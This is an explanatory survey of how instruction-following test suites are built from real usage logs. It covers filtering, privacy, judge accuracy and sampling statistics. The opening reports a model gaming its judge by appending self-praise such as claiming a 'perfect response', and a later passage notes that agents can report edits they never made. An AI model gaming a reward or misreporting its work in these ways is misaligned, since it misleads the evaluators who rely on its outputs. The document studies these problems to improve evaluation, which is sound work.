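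Early in the experiments, the model learned to praise its own answers. It added claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge scored the answers as if these claims were true. In the kindergarten example, the model followed each joke with a note on the conditions the joke met, then rewrote the whole set several times.

Besides training the judge, Meta added two criteria to every rubric. One asks whether the answer is free of odd material such as long self-evaluations, and the other asks whether it is complete, with no cut-off final sentence. According to He and colleagues, this fully solved the problem in their experiments, though their evidence is a comparison of example answers rather than a count. The two criteria also target tricks the researchers had already seen, so a model that found a subtler way to mislead the judge could still earn the reward.

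Even with the trained judge, the model made simple errors. One prompt asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points and a first paragraph of around 50 words. With the untrained judge, the model wrote a draft, repeatedly questioned its number of exclamation points, and rewrote the invitation until the text broke off. With the trained judge, it wrote a clean and friendly invitation, which the researchers present as a success. But that invitation has nine exclamation points and a first paragraph of 34 words, errors that a few lines of code would have caught.

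## Building test suites from real usage data

Even perfect grading is of little use to a developer if the test prompts are unlike anything users would send. A usage-derived suite takes its prompts from records of what people asked, so they should resemble real use. But researchers discard nearly all of these records when building the test, so it can only measure performance on the kinds of requests they keep.

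Two early suites, both from 2024, selected prompts for difficulty. WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues) picked 1,024 tasks from about a million recorded conversations, left out those that language models rated as easy, and gave the judge a checklist for each task. Arena-Hard grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries by topic, used a model to score the queries for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. Hard prompts separate strong models well, but a score on them can't show how often a model fails its users. Taking two prompts from every topic also gives a rare topic as much weight as a common one.

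### Whose requests get recorded

Researchers outside the large AI companies mostly depend on publicly released conversations. RealInstruct uses conversations from ShareGPT, where people posted their chats. WildIFEval and SEQUOR start from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations held between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena and a demonstration page for an early open model.

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses logs that an organization provided from its internal deployment of OpenClaw, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. All the sessions came from employees doing their ordinary jobs, rather than from people trying out a model for fun or picking their best conversations to share. But the employees all worked for one organization, and some may have avoided certain requests if they knew their employer kept the logs.

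The organization authorized the research in advance under its rules for employee data, but this does not mean that each employee consented, and employees may find it harder to refuse than visitors to a public website. Lv and colleagues took more care over what they published. They screened every candidate task for names, passwords, private addresses and confidential material, replaced what they could, and had a person review each finished task. A final audit of all 281 tasks found no remaining personal or confidential details.

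Privacy protection also changes what a suite contains. Lv and colleagues rejected tasks they could not make safe without changing their meaning, and the reviewers for RealInstruct rejected every instruction containing personal information. Some of the requests where tone matters most, such as cover letters or messages to a relative in hospital, include names, employers and illnesses. A developer can replace these details with invented ones and keep the constraints, but the new version may lose what made the tone hard to get right.

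Automatic safety filters can be crude enough to remove harmless requests. *SEQUOR* dropped every constraint that contained the letters "sex", "porn" or "nud". That rule would also remove a request for an Essex accent or a gentle nudge at the end of an email.

### What each pipeline removes

| Suite | Starting records | Main removals | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealInstruct | conversations from ShareGPT | everything after the first message; other languages; code; requests without constraints; requests that reviewers found unclear, harmful or personal | 302 reviewed instructions and 842 unreviewed ones |
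| WildIFEval | LMSYS-Chat-1M | everything after the first message; other languages; code; toxic language; 90% of the requests still left at that point | 7,523 requests |
| SEQUOR | LMSYS-Chat-1M | other languages; the requests themselves; constraints on content; constraints that fit few tasks, that models meet unasked, or on which judges often disagree | 1,446 constraints |
| RealClawBench | 450,766 calls to a model | sessions without tools; automatic messages; vague or very short requests; tasks that need subjective judgment | 281 tasks |

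RealInstruct's five filtering steps are the simplest. Ferraz and colleagues kept only the user's first message, removed non-English messages, used a small model to remove code and then to find requests with constraints, and read a subset themselves. An instruction entered the test set only if two reviewers independently judged it relevant.

Lior and colleagues selected requests using a model's confidence instead of human review. They asked Llama 3.1 405B whether each request contained constraints and kept the 10% for which it gave "yes" the highest probability. This gives clean data, but it favors people who spell out what they want. A parent who asks for help explaining photosynthesis to a daughter has set an audience without stating it as a rule, and that request probably ranks below one with a numbered list of demands. The suite's average of 3.25 constraints therefore comes from requests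 by unusually explicit users. Lior and colleagues also removed the few requests with more than eight constraints.

They also thinned out 15 constraints that each appeared in more than 40 requests, so that these would not dominate the score. This makes little difference to the results because it affects so few constraints. But a developer who wants to predict how often users will be disappointed would want the opposite, a suite in which common constraints count for more than rare ones.

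RealClawBench has the best-documented losses.

| Stage | Left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 | |
| Sessions, after grouping the calls | 110,170 | 75.6% |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 | 30.9% |
| After removing automatic messages | 40,713 | 46.5% |
| After quality checks | 6,995 | 82.8% |
| With an outcome that a program could check | 5,260 | 24.8% |
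| Developed into candidate tasks | 414 | 92.1% |
| Passed the final review | 281 | 32.1% |

One task remained for every 271 sessions with tools. The first drop is mostly due to grouping calls into sessions, since each session consists of many calls. The quality checks removed greetings, duplicates, requests containing secrets, and messages that only made sense as a continuation of earlier work. The count then fell from 5,260 to 414 when the researchers had to rebuild the user's files, rewrite the request so that it stood alone, and write a checking program for each task.

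Lv and colleagues drew their sample from the 40,713 cleaned sessions, before the quality checks, so that these losses would not change the mix of tasks. They sampled common task types in proportion to their frequency and guaranteed a minimum number of rare ones.

### Writing criteria and checking the graders

Once the requests are chosen, each one needs grading criteria. Ferraz and colleagues had reviewers correct GPT-4's lists of constraints, following rules that would suit most test suites. Each constraint must make sense on its own, unrelated conditions must be separated, no two constraints may repeat each other, and the list may include only what the user asked for. Reviewers were to change the model's wording only if the change would affect the grading. They all practiced on the same 15 instructions and discussed their disagreements before starting on the rest. Lior and colleagues had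 GPT-4o extract all of WildIFEval's constraints automatically, which made a much larger dataset possible but probably left more mistakes in it.

Next, each criterion needs a grader, usually a program for counts and formats and a model judge for the rest. A judge grading an agent also needs evidence of what the agent did. Lv and colleagues compared two model judges with human verdicts on all 281 tasks, using a scale with several verdicts, such as done, partial and failed. The judge given only the task, its rubric and the agent's final message matched the human verdict 31.7% of the time. The judge also given the agent's actions and the results of the checking programs matched it 81.5% of the time. An agent can report edits it never made, so a judge given only the report will often be wrong.

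The result of such a check also depends on which answers the developer uses. *SEQUOR* tested its judge, GPT-OSS 120B, on pairs of answers written by strong models, one meant to satisfy a constraint and the other meant to break it. The judge accepted 88.3% of the answers meant to satisfy the constraint and rejected 98.8% of those meant to break it. Deliberate violations are usually blatant, so the judge would probably miss more of the subtle violations that models produce when they are trying to comply. The 88.3% may understate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers inspected only some of the answers by hand and some may not have satisfied the constraint as intended. A better check would use ordinary answers from the models under test and include many that fail.

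### Keeping prompts out of training and up to date

When a test is built from a public dataset of conversations, models may be trained on the test requests. The requests in RealInstruct and WildIFEval were public before the tests existed. Pyatkin and colleagues avoided this problem with IFBench by using WildChat requests that had been kept private. A developer with its own logs should set the test requests aside before anyone trains on the rest. Splitting the logs by user and date also helps, since one person may send nearly the same request many times.

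A published suite eventually leaks into training data, and users' habits change. Lv and colleagues therefore reran their pipeline on later logs, which contained 11,638 sessions with tools and yielded 34 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 on the original 281 tasks, by 65.8% to 65.0%, but GPT-5.5 leads on the 34 new ones, by 71.6% to 61.8%. A score from 34 tasks can be off by up to 15 points either way, so the reversal may be chance. Small refreshes can reveal a large change in what users want, but they can't reliably rank the best models.

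Refreshing the test suite also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. One remedy is to run several models on both versions before retiring the old version, so that a harder set of prompts isn't mistaken for a decline in the models.

### Whether the filters bring back the bias

Tests like IFEval favor instructions that are easy to check, which is the main reason to build suites from real usage. Researchers who collect real requests but discard the ones that are hard to grade reintroduce the same bias. Suppose graders can apply clear criteria to 60% of users' requests but need judgment for the other 40%. A model that handles 90% of the first group well and 60% of the second handles 78% overall. The model will score 90% on a suite restricted to the first group, and making that suite larger will not correct the 12-point error.

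Ferraz and colleagues describe choosing between code checks and model judges as a trade-off between two kinds of measurement error, because code checks are more biased and model judges are less consistent.

Defenders of the filters can reply that an item graders can't grade reliably measures nothing, however realistic it is. If a judge passes good and bad answers equally often, its verdicts have no connection with the model's performance. This is correct for the extreme case, but most items fall short of it. If a judge passes a share $a$ of good answers and a share $b$ of bad ones, then a measured pass rate $m$ can be converted back into the true rate $x$:

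$$x = \frac{m - b}{a - b}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 85% of good answers ($a$) and 25% of bad ones ($b$), and a model's measured pass rate is 61%. The corrected rate is (0.61 − 0.25)/0.6 = 60%. The correction also divides the margin of error by $a - b$, so the developer needs almost three times as many prompts for the same precision when $a - b$ is 0.6, and about eleven times as many when it is 0.3. Hard-to-grade items therefore require more prompts, but they remain useful unless $a - b$ is close to zero. Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires trusted human verdicts, so the method helps little where people disagree.

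*SEQUOR* is a good test of both arguments because it explicitly filters out subjective constraints. Four smaller models each tried to follow a constraint while answering sampled tasks, 100 in all, and three judges decided whether they had succeeded. The constraint stayed in the pool if all three judges agreed in at least 70% of the cases. *SEQUOR* gives "Write a creative response" as an example of a constraint this step is meant to remove.

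The filter let through instructions that a program cannot check. About half of the published examples from the final pool concern humor, style or a persona, including "All responses must be snarky", "Make the answer absurd and hilarious" and "Use biblical prose". Most of these ask for exaggerated styles that a reader recognizes at once. A user at work is more likely to want a firm but friendly email, and judges probably disagree more about whether an answer achieves that.

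The 70% rule also has a statistical flaw. If each judge says yes to a share $p$ of the answers at random, all three will agree with probability

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3.$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is 25%, but for $p = 0.9$ it is 73%. A constraint that models nearly always satisfy can therefore pass the filter even if the judges' verdicts are independent, while one that models satisfy half the time needs real agreement to pass. The filter removes such a constraint even if the judges split on only 40% of the answers, far fewer than the 75% expected from coin tosses. A measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, would be fairer to constraints of medium difficulty, which are the most useful for comparing models.

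Two other decisions probably changed the pool more than the subjectivity filter did. From the start, the researchers left out content constraints, the most common kind in both RealInstruct and WildIFEval, because these were harder to extract and rarely suited other tasks. They also kept only constraints that suited at least 70% of the tasks they were paired with, so that any constraint could be attached to any conversation. For example, "Answer in at most 100 words" passes, but a request to include a Python function does not. Both decisions were meant to make constraints reusable across prompts, a goal that also shaped IFEval. Neither addressed unreliable grading, so the reply about unreliable items does not justify them.

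RealClawBench comes closer to the original criticism, since Lv and colleagues removed every task that needed subjective or aesthetic judgment. They argue that the suite still matches real use, and support this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the 76,155 sessions and the final tasks. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same categories, with $M$ as their average,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

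The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. It was below 0.05 for task type, the number of user messages, the number of available tools and the number of times the agent used them.

A low divergence is only weak evidence that the suite matches real usage. When an even split between two categories becomes 75 to 25, the divergence is only 0.049. More importantly, none of the four measures concerns subjectivity. Suppose half of the employees who wanted a web page cared mainly about how it looked. If the suite replaces their requests with others that require only a working page, the share of web-page tasks and the divergence both stay the same.

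In one published task, the agent writes code for an educational animation. A program checks that the file is in the right place and contains valid code, the required scenes and certain content, but it does not check whether the animation is good. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that such programs may miss design quality, ease of maintenance and useful partial progress.

In a task about fixing a security leak, the checking program also required the agent to print a confirmation message. Some agents made a mostly correct fix but failed because they left out the message. Despite the problems in these two examples, their test suite is much closer to these employees' work than other tests are. Across a shared set of task categories, its divergence from the original sessions was 0.146, compared with 0.615 for SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair.

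### OpenAI's internal test

Companies that run their own models can look at use that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) describes an internal instruction-following test that draws on developers' use cases and feedback. Its six named categories are:

- following a format, such as XML or Markdown
- avoiding something, for example not telling the user to contact support
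- carrying out steps in a given order
- including certain content, such as the amount of protein in every nutrition plan
- sorting the output, for example by population
- admitting when the model does not know or the request is out of scope

A program could check most of the format and sorting instructions. It would have more trouble recognizing all the ways of sending a user to customer support, or determining whether the model lacked the information. None of the six categories covers tone or audience, perhaps because the test represents developers' needs. R&D World quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying it "mimics how an API developer uses our model". Developers write standing rules for software products, and people chatting with an assistant may care about other things.

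The announcement gives scores on the hard part of the internal test alongside scores on IFEval.

| Model | Internal test, hard prompts | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| o1 (high) | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | 50.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2% | 78.4% |

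Of the 28 pairs of models, 23 are in the same order on both tests. The order differs among the top three, where GPT-4.5 is first on the internal test and third on IFEval. It also differs for GPT-4.1 nano, which is slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the internal test but 6.5 points behind it on IFEval. The sizes of the gaps differ even more. GPT-4.1 scores 6.4 points higher than GPT-4o on IFEval but 19.9 points higher on the internal test, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have underestimated the improvement on hard prompts of this kind.

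OpenAI had reason to present its new model favorably, and outsiders can't inspect the prompts or repeat the scores. OpenAI also says it worked closely with developers to optimize GPT-4.1 for their tasks, so the model and the test may reflect some of the same feedback. Even so, GPT-4.1 is not first in the table. Similarly, in 2026, training on code checks raised the score of T-Tech's model on a Russian IFEval but lowered it on a comparison drawn from the company's own traffic.

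### Tasks from companies that use agents

Many companies have no test like OpenAI's. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

The researchers then built 94 agent tasks with seven companies in four stages. They chose partners that had suitable work and were willing to share anonymized data, spent about a month with each one learning what it needed, turned those needs into tasks in a standard format, and revised the grading three or four times after trial runs.

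Talking to the partners revealed requirements that no log would have contained. One company first described its task as converting Word documents to JSON. Meetings revealed that the agent had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields in a form, and check the result against further constraints. A researcher with only the original request would have written criteria for a much easier task.

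Lu and colleagues also found a way to grade some open-ended instructions. In one task, the agent reads 24 résumés for an internship and picks six candidates. The requirements include a past internship of more than three months and a passion for cutting-edge technology. The program compares the agent's choices with the candidates the company chose to interview. This gives a definite answer to a question that takes judgment, but it treats one company's decision as correct when another recruiter might reasonably have chosen differently.

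The researchers acknowledge that the method loses some information when experts break an overall judgment into separate checks. Partners were reluctant to share criteria that contained commercial knowledge. Several also raised their standards as agents improved during the project, so the rubrics needed continual revision. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for many of the tasks and also the model in the best-scoring system, so the grading may have favored that system.

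That system, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 out of 100, but the same model scored 53.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users use the whole product, so a company should test the product it sells as well as the model inside it.

### Alternatives to logged requests

Experts can write prompts that involve no private data and cover work that nobody has logged. Surge AI, which sells this kind of work, has released ComplexConstraints, a set of 75 expert-written prompts with 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. The company argues that leading models have largely mastered the simpler constraints in AdvancedIF. Experts know which details matter in their field, but their prompts can't show how often users ask for them. A 70% pass rate on 75 prompts also has a margin of error of about ten points, and the large number of criteria doesn't make up for having so few prompts.

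Simulated users make long conversations easier to test. *SEQUOR* used a language model to invent a day of activities for each of 200 personas and write 50 questions that each persona might ask. It then paired the questions at random with constraints that came from real people, so a persona with practical questions might want every answer in the style of a rap battle.

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues end each simulated conversation when the user's patience runs out instead of after a fixed number of messages. This is closer to how people behave, since a user who keeps getting bad answers will leave. Checking whether the simulated patience is realistic requires records of real users.

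Live votes, as on Chatbot Arena, come from people judging answers to their own requests. They show which answer a user preferred, but not which constraint the other answer broke, and nobody can rerun them on a later model. Users' actions can also serve as votes. Windsurf, a coding tool, told OpenAI that scores on its internal benchmark correlate strongly with how often code changes are accepted at the first review. With such a correlation, a company can use a repeatable test as a substitute for its customers' decisions, and check from time to time that the correlation still holds.

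Complaints in follow-up messages may be the most neglected source. When a user replies "I said no hashtags", the person who set the constraint has graded the answer. But users who don't complain aren't necessarily satisfied. If 10% of answers break a constraint and users complain about three in ten of those, only 3% of conversations will contain a complaint, and a model with more patient users will appear to make fewer mistakes. Some apparent complaints also come from users who have changed their minds.

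A user's complaint about an old answer shows what the user wanted, including things the first message left out. The complaint can't be used directly to grade a new model, but a researcher can turn it into a criterion for any future answer to the same request. RealInstruct and WildIFEval discarded everything after the first message, so they lack this evidence.

### A design for 100,000 logged requests

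Suppose a company has 100,000 logged requests that it is allowed to use for testing and wants a suite of 400. A simple random sample weights requests by frequency, since each pick is 30 times as likely to be something 3,000 people ask for as something 100 people ask for. Ten attempts by one user at the same task should count once, but similar requests from different users should all stay in. It is also sensible to take at most one request per user, so that one heavy user or an automated script can't dominate the suite.

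If a model passes 70% of the 400 prompts, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.045,$$

or about 4.5 points either way. The size of the log hardly matters, and a draw of 400 from a million requests would have almost the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

A random draw would include very few rare requests. In the invented log below, legal letters make up 2% of requests, so about eight would enter the suite. A 70% pass rate on eight prompts has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. The company can include 40 legal letters instead and slightly fewer of the other requests.

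| Type of request | In the log | Proportional sample | Adjusted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a text | 45,000 | 180 | 166 |
| Finding information | 35,000 | 140 | 129 |
| Writing something new | 18,000 | 72 | 65 |
| Legal letters | 2,000 | 8 | 40 |

The margin of error for legal letters falls to about 14 points. To keep these letters from distorting the total, the company multiplies each type's pass rate by that type's share of the log and adds the results, as Lv and colleagues propose for RealClawBench. If the pass rate is 70% for every type, the margin of error on the total rises only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

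When two versions of a model are tested on the same 400 prompts, the margin of error for the difference in their scores depends on how many prompts only one version passes. Suppose the new version passes 48 that the old one failed, and fails 32 that the old one passed. The net gain is 16 prompts, or four points, with a margin of about 4.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With 1,600 prompts and the same proportions, the margin would be 2.2 points, well below the four-point gain.

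No grader the company can afford will reliably grade some of the 400 requests. If the company drops 60 of them and the model passes 255 of the other 340, the measured pass rate is 75%. The true rate for all 400 is between 64%, if the model failed all 60, and 79%, if it passed them all. That 15-point range comes from the filter alone and is wider than the full width of the sampling margin, but readers won't see it if the company publishes only the 75%.

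The company could instead have ten people read each of the 60 answers. At the rate Ferraz and colleagues paid their annotators, the 600 verdicts would cost about $180. If most readers approved of 36 of the answers, the pass rate for all 400 would be about 73%.
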